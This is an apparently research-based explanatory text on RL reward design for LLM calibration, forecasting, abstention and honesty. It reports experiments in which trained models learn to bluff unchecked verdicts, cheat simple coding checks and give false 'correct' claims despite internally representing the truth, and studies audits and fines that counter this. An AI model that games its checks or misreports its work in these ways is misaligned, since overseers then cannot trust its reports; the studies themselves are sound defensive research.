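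*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used a Brier reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before a given date and stated the probability of an event. The researchers started with 10,000 market questions and later added about 100,000 that a program had generated from news. They tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions.

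| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. The improvement in calibration is smaller and less certain than in the question-answering experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the ReMax result runs from 0.041 to 0.082, just below the untrained model's error.

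Standard GRPO again made the model overconfident. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without normalization. But the model trained without normalization sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text. These penalties do not depend on the stated probability, so they do not change which forecast is best.

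Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, because it overfitted severely on repeated questions. A resolved question has a fixed outcome, so every further reward for it favors a report of 0 or 1. To learn to say 70%, a model needs many similar questions, about 70% of which resolve as yes. The convergence theorems assume a fresh random reward each time, which repeated training on a resolved question does not provide.

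Later systems use other methods to train on fresh outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a search agent trained in a single pass over about 2,100 questions that all resolved after its base model was released. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents made better forecasts after eight days of training on live questions with a Brier reward.

Another option is to replace the outcome with a less noisy target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats the current market price as the true probability. Small Qwen models trained this way on 512 questions beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The price also gives each report a fixed reward, which avoids the bias from normalization. However, the model also learns any errors in the market's prices.

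### Different rules with the same best report

The same report is best under every strictly proper rule, but models trained on different rules can still differ. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B under five rules. Each run used GRPO without normalization for 200 steps on the same 7,076 news questions. On 965 new questions, calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.054 with the spherical score.

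The other two rules come from a family that lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. One put more weight on low probabilities and reached 0.045. The other concentrated its weight near 50% and reached only 0.095. It penalizes a small error at 10% about 1,300 times less than the same error at 50%. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many accurate forecasts should have been low, where the reward was nearly flat. Because all questions share one learning rate, the model would learn very slowly about unlikely events. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

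Tan and colleagues produced such differences deliberately by designing strictly proper rewards that penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse. In general, the less a reward penalized overconfidence, the more overconfident the trained model was. The main exception was a model that often failed to follow the answer format. With unlimited training and a flexible enough model, all these rewards would lead to the same confidence, so the differences come from imperfect optimization.

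### Calibration on new subjects

Calibration only partly carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other datasets. Calibration error varied widely across the datasets, but averaged 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term added.

| Dataset | Accuracy with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error with Brier term |
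|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The correctness-only model states 85–100% confidence on every dataset, which happens to suit CommonsenseQA. The model trained with the Brier term seems to adjust its confidence too little for a dataset's difficulty. Its calibration errors imply an average confidence of at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If most of the errors on each dataset lie in one direction, its average confidence was only about 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy was 79 points higher.

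Bani-Harouni and colleagues also had mixed results with their TriviaQA model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the untrained model. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.293, about the same as without training, but ranking improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

External classifiers transferred less well. The one that did slightly better than the trained Llama model on TriviaQA had errors of 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues' best classifier had an average error of 0.24 on new subjects, close to the 0.21 of their own method. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing power, which would show whether reinforcement learning itself causes the difference.

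### Consistency, hedging and round numbers

Damani and colleagues checked whether a model's confidence was consistent. When the model assessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. It varied more when the model attempted the question again from scratch, which could lead to a different answer. They also added up the model's confidence in different answers to the same question. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was overconfident.

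How often a model repeats an answer is also a measure of its confidence. For the untrained Llama model on TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that this measure had a calibration error of 0.113 and a ranking score of 0.82. The trained model's confidence ratings did better on both and required only one answer. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence made majority voting more accurate, so stated confidence contained information that the frequency of the answers did not.

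A model that always stated its average accuracy would be well calibrated, but its ranking would be 0.5. The main models did not do this, since their rankings were 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on HotpotQA, but other results come closer to it. When Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2, calibration error fell from 0.38 with a reward for correctness alone to 0.09 with the Brier term added, while ranking rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. That model had mostly learned to state lower probabilities, and had learned little about which answers were more likely to be wrong. In the comparison of five forecasting rules, ranking also rose only slightly, from 0.72 to between 0.74 and 0.75.

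The evidence on whether models settle on a few values is less clear. The HotpotQA model used the whole scale, with many ratings between 0.4 and 0.8, but Ma and colleagues found that the combined reward drove confidence toward the extremes in their Qwen3-8B runs. Normalization could cause this. Damani and colleagues had removed it, but Ma and colleagues use it in their own method. If they also used it with the combined reward, the two results may not conflict. Histograms with ten bins also cannot show whether a model prefers round numbers such as 0.7 to values such as 0.68, and the Llama model could choose from only eleven ratings.

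## Rewards with the same starting average that end in honesty or bluffing

A proper scoring rule can score any forecast once the outcome is known, but no number of passed tests can confirm that a program is correct. A model rewarded for saying "correct" whenever nobody finds a bug can earn that reward by bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov studied when training leads a model to bluff.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

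In the code task, the model reads a specification and a short Python function. One specification asks for the nth term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises by d. The right program returns a + (n − 1)·d, and the buggy version returns a + (n − 2)·d. If the model answers "correct", it earns b, whether or not that is true. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input as a certificate. It earns r if a checker finds that the program returns the wrong output on that input, and nothing otherwise. For example, the input a = 1, n = 5, d = 2 earns r when the program is the buggy version, which returns 7 instead of 9.

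An attempt is an honest verdict with its certificate, whether or not the certificate is valid. The share of attempts that the checker accepts before training is p.

Most of the experiments used a logic task in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The task is to determine whether a goal follows from the facts. A proof certifies "derivable", and a complete list of everything that follows certifies "underivable". The reward was 1 for a valid proof, b = 0.6 for "derivable" without one, and r for "underivable" with a valid list. In the third task, a model could answer a school mathematics problem or output "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward.

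The researchers deliberately left gaps in these rewards. They could have checked both Datalog verdicts but left one unchecked to imitate bugs that tests miss. Every buggy program also failed a hidden test that didn't count toward the reward. When the researchers rewarded only valid certificates on Datalog, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest.

The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Honesty on Datalog is the share of underivable problems that the model calls underivable. On mathematics, it is the share of problems that the model answers. A run survived if its final honesty was at least 60% and collapsed if it was at most 20%.

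### When an honest attempt pays more than a bluff

Suppose GRPO samples n answers to an underivable problem, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts. The average reward in the group is expected to be [k·b + (n − k)·p·r]/n. Subtracting it from each answer's expected reward gives the average advantages:

A(bluff) = (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

A(attempt) = k/n · (pr − b)

Whatever the mix, the update favors attempts when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. If b is 0.6 and p is 0.77, r must be above 0.78 for the update to favor attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether this ratio, with p measured before training, predicts if a run ends in honesty or bluffing.

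| Task and model | p | Nearest ratio at which all runs collapsed | Nearest ratio at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
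| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, but the table gives only a rough threshold because several of the intervals are wide and most of their endpoints are based on only one run each.

Changing p within one model gives a sharper test. Extra training that rewarded only valid certificates raised p on three-level problems from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then trained the original and the improved model with the same payments, r = 0.831 and b = 0.6. The original model, with a ratio of 0.92, survived in none of three runs, while the improved model, with a ratio of 1.07, survived in all three.

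### A lottery with the same starting average

In two conditions, models ended up honest at ratios slightly below 1, where bluffs initially earned more than honest attempts. The checker rewards only valid certificates, so training makes the model better at writing them. In what Bottman and Oblomkov call a race, honesty recovers if attempts come to earn more than bluffs while the model is still making enough attempts.

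They tested the explanation with a lottery that ignored the certificate. An honest verdict on an underivable problem earned r with a fixed probability equal to the starting p, so at the start of training, attempts earned the same on average under the lottery as under the checker.

At a ratio of 0.95 on two-level problems, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with the checker, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, it fell to 1% or less. With the checker, the share of valid certificates rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, so the average reward for an attempt rose from 0.57 to about 0.64, more than the 0.60 for a bluff. Under the lottery, the average reward for an attempt was 0.57 regardless of its certificate's quality.

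Of the 12-point rise in the share of valid certificates, about 11 points came from better certificates and 1 from the model attempting easier problems. The researchers separated the two effects by comparing attempts late in training with the original model's attempts on the same problems.

The two rewards have the same average only over the certificates that the starting model writes. The checker gives 0.737 for a valid certificate and nothing for an invalid one, while the lottery gives 0.57 on average for either. The lottery is therefore not an unbiased version of the checker's reward, and it has a different best answer. The checker gives a valid certificate more reward than a bluff, but under the lottery at this ratio, a bluff always gets more reward on average, so the lottery runs that collapsed had learned the answer with the higher average reward.

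The comparison shows that rewards with the same starting average can lead to honesty or bluffing, but it does not isolate the effect of variance. Both rewards initially gave 0.737 for about 77% of attempts and nothing for the rest, so their overall variance was also the same. An experiment on variance would change it while keeping the average reward for each answer fixed, for example by giving double the reward for a valid certificate half the time and nothing otherwise. The lottery runs above the threshold suggest that random rewards alone do not cause bluffing. The single runs at ratios of 1.07 and 3.0 ended 87% and 100% honest.

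A checker does not guarantee honesty either. At a ratio of 0.80, a valid certificate earned 0.621, slightly more than a bluff. But attempts would have had to be valid about 97% of the time to earn as much on average as bluffs, and all three checked runs collapsed into bluffing. Once nearly every group consists entirely of bluffs, nearly all advantages are zero, so the update has almost nothing to reinforce.

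Close to the threshold, chance decides the result. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, although the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. The researchers' simple model of the race, fitted to runs at other ratios, gave each run at 0.93 a 15–59% chance of surviving.

Before the runs on three-level problems finished, they also recorded a prediction that, at a ratio of 0.92, each checked run would have a 4–13% chance of surviving and every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. By the time the certificates in the checked runs were good enough for attempts to earn more than bluffs, the model was making few attempts.

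### How correct programs pull the model toward bluffing

The simple ratio leaves out problems where the unchecked verdict is true. Half the programs in the code task are correct, and training rightly reinforces the verdict "correct" on them. The model uses the same parameters for every program, so this also makes "correct" more likely on buggy ones.

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the program's group of n answers pushes the model toward "buggy" by an average of

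(n − 1) · h · (1 − h) · (expected reward for "buggy" − expected reward for "correct").

The push vanishes when h is near 0 or 1, because the group then contains only one verdict. Adding up the pushes from both kinds of program gives the condition for honesty on buggy programs to rise:

W_t · (p̃r − b) − s · W_o · c > 0.

Dividing by W_t · b turns this into

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · W_o · c / (W_t · b).

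| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r, b | Payments for a valid certificate and for the unchecked verdict |
| p̃ | Share of attempts that are valid, giving more weight to buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts |
| W_t | Sum of h(1 − h) over buggy programs, which measures how undecided the model is about them |
| W_o | The same sum over correct programs |
| c | Average loss from calling a correct program buggy instead of correct |
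| s | Effect of an update on one kind of program on verdicts about the other, relative to the effect of buggy programs on each other |
| κ | Extra margin needed to overcome the pull from correct programs |

The derivation assumes each step is small enough for a linear approximation. It replaces the interaction between each pair of programs with the average for that kind of pair, and assumes these averages are positive. It also treats the verdict as a single yes-or-no choice and ignores how updates to the certificate affect it. The result gives the direction of one step, but both p̃ and κ change as training continues.

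The researchers measured s from the models' gradients before training and found values between 0.89 and 1.03. An update therefore moved the verdict on both kinds of problem by nearly the same amount, as if it shifted a single bias toward one verdict.

### The early dip and the ceiling

As the model becomes sure about correct programs, W_o shrinks and so does κ. A run with a ratio slightly above 1 should therefore move toward bluffing at first and then return toward honesty. On two-level Datalog problems, 1 + κ started at about 3.7 and fell to p̃r/b between steps 11 and 18. Runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to 84–94%, then returned to 94–98%. The recovery began only at about step 30, partly because Adam's running average of gradients still included earlier gradients that favored bluffing.

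The dip was far deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder labeled buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. Removing correct programs from the training data eliminated the dip. The model labeled 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10, but by step 30 it also labeled every correct program buggy.

Influence in the other direction creates a ceiling. If honest verdicts on buggy programs earn too much, updates from those programs push the model to call correct programs buggy. This happens when

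p̃r/b > 1 + W_o · c / (s′ · W_t · b),

where s′ measures the effect of buggy programs on correct ones, relative to the effect of correct programs on each other. The researchers calculated a ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models. The table shows the share of each kind of program that the models judged correctly after 100 steps, or 200 for Phi at 1.25.

| pr/b | Qwen: buggy | Qwen: correct | Phi: buggy | Phi: correct |
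|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The test set contained equal numbers of buggy and correct programs. Overall, the Qwen model judged 73% of programs correctly before training, about 77% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. The ratio of 3 looked best when honesty was measured only on buggy programs. Each figure comes from a single run.

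### How normalization would move the threshold

All of these runs omitted GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that including it would lower the threshold on two-level Datalog problems from about 1 to 0.77, where r equals b. They did not train a model to test this.

Suppose r is 0.7 and b is 0.6. A valid certificate earns 0.1 more than a bluff, and an invalid one earns 0.6 less. In a group with four bluffs and four valid certificates, normalization gives each certificate an advantage of 1. If all four certificates are invalid, each gets −1. The loss of 0.6 therefore counts no more than the gain of 0.1, and groups whose certificates are all valid are common enough on this task that attempting a certificate has a higher average advantage than bluffing. This distortion, which also makes forecasters overconfident, would favor honesty here because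 the honest answer usually earns slightly more.

### Paying generously at first

Early in training, certificates are at their worst and the pull from other problems is strongest. A designer who wants to end with a low ratio can therefore start with a high one. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level model at a ratio of 3.0 for 100 steps, then cut r to give a ratio of 0.95, calculated with the original p. Because certificates had improved by then, the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep dip in honesty of models trained at 0.95 from the start. Bluffs reappeared after the cut, reached about 8% of answers, and became rare again.

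When the researchers ran the generous phase with the lottery, the model stayed honest but its certificates did not improve. After the cut, with the checker back, honesty fell to 29% and then recovered to 83%.

The improved three-level model is a second example, since rewarding only valid certificates is also a generous phase. It stayed at least 67% honest under rewards that had reduced the original model's honesty to 4–15%. However, it had also trained for 200 extra steps, and the researchers tested only one generously trained model at each depth with the checker.

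### What the collapsed models still represent

The linear probe fitted before training still separated derivable from underivable problems in all ten collapsed two-level models. Positive probe scores mean "derivable", and training had moved the underivable problems in these models to average scores between +2 and +13, while derivable ones averaged +22 to +27. In models that ended honest, underivable problems averaged between −9 and −18.

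In the honest models, including those that had collapsed and recovered, the probe was still 91–99.6% accurate with its original cutoff. On three-level problems, it was less accurate to begin with, but in the six collapsed models it still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 90–95% of the time. These results support describing the collapse as bluffing because they show that the information was available just before the model answered. However, a probe cannot show whether the model used that information.

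### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

The rule that pr/b must exceed 1 is a version of one that Chow (1970) derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which gives the best policy for a classifier that can decline to classify. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

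Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability p, its average reward is p − λ(1 − p), so answering is better when p > λ/(1 + λ). Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives r = 1 + λ for a right answer, b = λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The condition pr/b > 1 is then the same as Chow's. The guaranteed reward now goes to "I don't know", so a collapsed model says this even when it could answer.

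Most tests of language models set λ to zero, which makes guessing at least as good as abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers therefore select models that guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 3 points when t is 75%.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from the factual benchmark SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, but a penalty of one point per mistake would put GPT-5-mini far ahead. This example is about evaluation and does not test what gradient training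 on such penalties would do.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with penalties for wrong answers on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of the model's answers were wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

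Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race explains this pattern. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining only if more than 91% of answers are right, and with a penalty of 20, only if more than 95% are. A model that becomes accurate enough in time can return to answering. Mohamadi and colleagues instead interpret the temporary abstention as the model learning which puzzles to attempt. Nobody has run a lottery on this task to separate the two explanations.

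The mathematics experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov is consistent with this race between rising accuracy and growing abstention. The starting model was right in 70% of its answers, which puts the break-even penalty at 2.34. At a penalty of 2.9, accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, and the model still answered 94% of test problems after 100 steps. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached 77% and 80% in two runs, short of the required 90%, and both models abstained on at least 99% of problems. They abstained even on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, which Chow's rule would have them answer if applied to each problem separately. The models had learned one response for almost all problems, based roughly on their average accuracy.

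*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a similar collapse in a maze where the agent could reach a goal for a reward of 1 or retreat to a safe square for a reward of c. With RLOO, the agent almost never retreated when c was 0.1 and always did when c was 0.3 or more. The paper attributes the collapse to vanishing gradients, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov emphasize which option earns more reward at the start. These explanations are compatible, because the initial rewards can determine which option the agent comes to favor, and the vanishing gradient can keep it there.

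The remedy in that paper replaces expected reward with

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)).

This objective is highest when the model always answers problems it would get right with probability q ≥ c, as under Chow's rule. For q < c, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain. If c is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the model would still answer 40% of the time. These extra attempts keep it from settling on abstention. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% with a reward for correctness alone to 8.9% with this objective, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points.

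That model also learned to adjust its caution to instructions in the prompt. But when Mohamadi and colleagues stated the penalty in the prompt, their model responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures of this kind to unstable reward scales and to the loss of information about the target during training. With both problems corrected, its models were well calibrated and followed user-specified confidence targets.

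## Sparse checks and large penalties

A model can learn to bluff when the check used in training cannot distinguish its bluffs from true answers. A better check often exists but is too slow or expensive to run on every answer. An expert may have time to read only a few reports, or the budget may cover a full set of tests for only a few programs. The designer can then use the better check on a small share of the answers and penalize the false ones it finds heavily enough to make up for those that go unchecked.

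### A fine's average and its variance

The idea comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if its expected utility exceeds that of their alternatives. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, a fine F with probability p then deters exactly as much as a certain fine of pF. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so if all offenders were indifferent to risk, society would do best to make p very small and F very large. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its size, and that no prominent theory explained this view.

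Becker's rule seems to apply to a policy-gradient learner, which is risk-neutral in its average update, but the rule covers only the average fine. The fine's variance is p(1 − p)F², which equals 1/p − 1 when pF is 1, so it grows as p falls. The last column of the table shows how many bluffs it takes to reach a 50% chance of at least one fine.

| Audit probability | Fine | Average fine | Variance | Bluffs for an even chance of a fine |
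|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 | about 34 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 | about 14 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 | about 3 |

The number of samples a learner needs grows with the variance of its rewards. If the fines are the main source of noise, a 2% audit rate requires about 12 times as many samples as a 20% rate. At 2%, 49 of every 50 bluffs go unpunished, and each unpunished bluff makes bluffing more likely. The occasional fine then moves the model 50 times as far as a fine of 1 would.

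People who learn from experience also respond to more than the average loss. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, certain actions carried a 10% chance of losing 40% of one's points for one group of participants, and a 40% chance of losing 10% for another. The expected loss was the same, but the groups behaved differently. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* found that mild, frequent punishment led to more avoidance than severe, infrequent punishment. When people instead choose once from a description of the odds, the rare, severe loss can deter them more. In one experiment in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, 83% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. A model in training is in the same position as people who learn from experience, because it learns about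 penalties only by receiving them.

### Rare severe audits against frequent mild ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's rule on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. During training, a small reward model scored the language model's answers, and the average of two larger reward models served as the trusted score. An unaudited answer earned the small reward model's score. An audited answer earned the trusted score, minus a fine if the small reward model had overrated it by more than a tolerance. The fine was F points for each point of overrating above the tolerance, which the researchers chose so that 90% of the starting model's answers fell within it.

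They kept pF at 1 and did three 600-step runs at each of three audit rates. Each step used 512 answers, so at first only about one answer per step would have been fined at a 2% audit rate, and about ten at 20%.

The audits fed the trusted score into training, so the result needed a separate measure. Two other language models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The table gives the trained model's win rate and the unbacked share, which is the part of the gain in the small model's score that the trusted score did not match.

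| Audits | F | Win rate | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 2% of answers | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 5% of answers | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 20% of answers | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 5% of answers, no fines | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| All answers, no fines | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three audit rates with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065), whereas Becker's rule predicts no difference. Nearly all of the increase came between the 2% and 5% audit rates. Rare, severe audits halved the unbacked share, so the model collected less undeserved reward, but its answers hardly improved.

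Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to variance. They used RLOO without standard-deviation normalization, so nothing limited the size of an advantage. The most negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at a 20% audit rate and −28.7 at 2%, so a few fined answers could dominate an update. All conditions used the same learning rate. Baudry and colleagues found that the safe learning rate falls as the average squared reward rises, which suggests that the rare fines needed smaller steps and a longer run.

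Frequent audits have another advantage besides lower variance, and the experiment does not fully separate the two. Every audited answer earns the trusted score, so a model audited at 20% trains on ten times as much trusted reward as one audited at 2%. To measure the effect of this extra reward, the researchers ran audits that replaced the score but imposed no fine. At a 5% audit rate, these raised the win rate by 0.014, compared with 0.043 for audits with fines. The researchers conclude that the gain comes more from deterrence than from the extra trusted reward.

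That control covers only the 5% rate. If the benefit of trusted reward grew in proportion to the audit rate, 20% audits without fines would add 0.056, more than the 0.048 that 20% audits with fines added. The benefit cannot stay proportional all the way to 100%, since scoring every answer with the trusted check added only 0.091, but the benefit of 20% audits without fines is unknown. A cleaner test would audit 20% of answers in every run and vary only the fines, comparing a fine of 5 every time with a fine of 50 one time in ten.

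The experiment also concerns answer quality in general, and truth is only part of that. The small reward model favored confident details. Models trained on it without audits invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in answer to 97% of test questions, up from 83% before training. The researchers did not report this test for the audited models.

### Weighting a correction by the audit probability

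Becker's rule leaves the designer to choose pF. Inverse-probability weighting determines the size of the correction from the audit itself. Let w be the reward that the cheap check gives an answer and t the reward that the trusted check would give. The designer audits the answer with probability p, and m is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The payment is

R = w + (m/p) · (t − w).

Since m averages p, the payment averages w + (t − w) = t, exactly as if the designer had checked everything. Its variance is

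(t − w)² · (1 − p)/p.

Suppose a bluff gets a reward of 1 from the routine check but deserves 0. If each answer has a 10% chance of being audited, an unaudited bluff gets 1 and an audited one gets 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, so the average reward is 0 and the variance is 9. If the designer only changed an audited bluff's reward to 0, bluffs would still get 0.9 on average. An answer that the routine check scores correctly gets the same reward whether or not it is audited.

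Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied such designs for GRPO. In their setup, a cheap check gives a reward of a to each answer it accepts and b to a well-formed answer it rejects. A cheat is an answer that the cheap check accepts and the trusted check would reject. If the auditor checks cheat i with probability πᵢ and changes its reward from a to cᵢ, the average change in reward is

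πᵢ · (cᵢ − a).

Without normalization, the update is linear in the rewards, so Li and colleagues conclude that its average depends on the audits only through these products. If the products stay the same, the average is the same whether the auditor checks answers one by one or in whole groups, and whether penalties are rare and large or frequent and small.

This lemma is the counterpart of Becker's rule for a gradient learner, and like that rule, it describes only the average. It also covers only the gradient itself. Gradient clipping and optimizers such as Adam transform the gradient nonlinearly, so the average step can still depend on the noise.

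### How normalization caps a penalty

Standard GRPO breaks this equivalence, because a very large penalty on one answer also increases the standard deviation that divides every advantage in its group. Li and colleagues proved that in a group of K answers, no advantage can fall below

−(K − 1)/√K,

however large the penalty. As the penalty grows, every other answer's advantage approaches +1/√K. In a group of eight, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35.

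They give an example with four cheats that earn 1.2 each and four honest failures that earn 0.2 each. The designer wants a cheat to earn −0.8 on average and audits 28% of accepted answers, so inverse-probability weighting gives a caught cheat

1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94.

If the auditor catches one of the four cheats, that cheat's advantage is −2.42. The other three each get +0.59, and the honest failures each get +0.17. The update therefore reinforces the uncaught cheats more than the honest failures.

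Each entry in the next table is the sum of the four cheats' advantages divided by the group size, averaged over which cheats the auditor catches. A positive number means the update favors cheating.

| | No audits | Every answer audited | 28% audited, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Also divided by standard deviation | +0.468 | −0.468 | +0.016 |

Without normalization, the weighted audits have exactly the same average effect as checking everything. Normalization weakens them: they cancel almost all of the push toward cheating in this group, whereas a full audit reverses it. As the audit probability falls toward zero, the normalized result approaches that of no audits, because a larger penalty no longer makes up for a smaller chance of being caught.

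Training confirmed the calculation. On one of Li and colleagues' two tasks, weighted audits without normalization reduced cheating to 0.8% of answers. In a matching run with normalization, cheating leveled off at 19%.

Designers can avoid the cap by correcting the advantages after normalization instead of the rewards before it. Li and colleagues tested such a method, which they credit to Sakib and colleagues. The auditor checks each group with probability q. In an audited group, the algorithm computes normalized advantages from both the original rewards and the trusted ones. It then subtracts the original advantages from the trusted ones, divides the difference by q, and adds the result to the original advantages. On average, this gives exactly the advantages of a full audit.

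### Two coding tasks

In the first task, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote small programs to solve arithmetic puzzles. In the second, a 4-billion-parameter model worked on programming problems from the website LeetCode. Both models could pass the simple check without solving the problem. Li and colleagues started from models that already cheated in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for 40 more steps. They audited 28% of accepted answers in Countdown-Code and 33% in LeetCode.

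The researchers' own design is deliberately biased. It does not try to reproduce the average of a full audit, but spends its checks where cheating gains the most. If k of the K answers in a group pass the cheap check and the rest earn b, normalization gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

In a group of 16 answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one accepted and 0.56 if 12 are accepted. The auditor therefore checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted answers, until the budget runs out.

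A caught cheat gets 2b − a, which is as far below b, the reward for an honest failure, as the cheat's original reward a was above it. If all the accepted answers in a group are cheats, this exactly reverses every advantage. Giving them b instead would make all rewards in the group equal, so the group would have no effect on training.

Giving caught cheats a lower reward than honest failures mattered even when the researchers checked every accepted answer. In three LeetCode runs where the two earned the same, 21%, 1% and 8% of answers were still cheats at the end. Lowering the reward for caught cheats eliminated cheating. Correct answers earned the most in both cases, but a model that cannot find a correct answer gains nothing from failing honestly if a caught cheat earns just as much. Correct answers that also contained the shortcut still earned full reward, which helped preserve the habit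 of using it.

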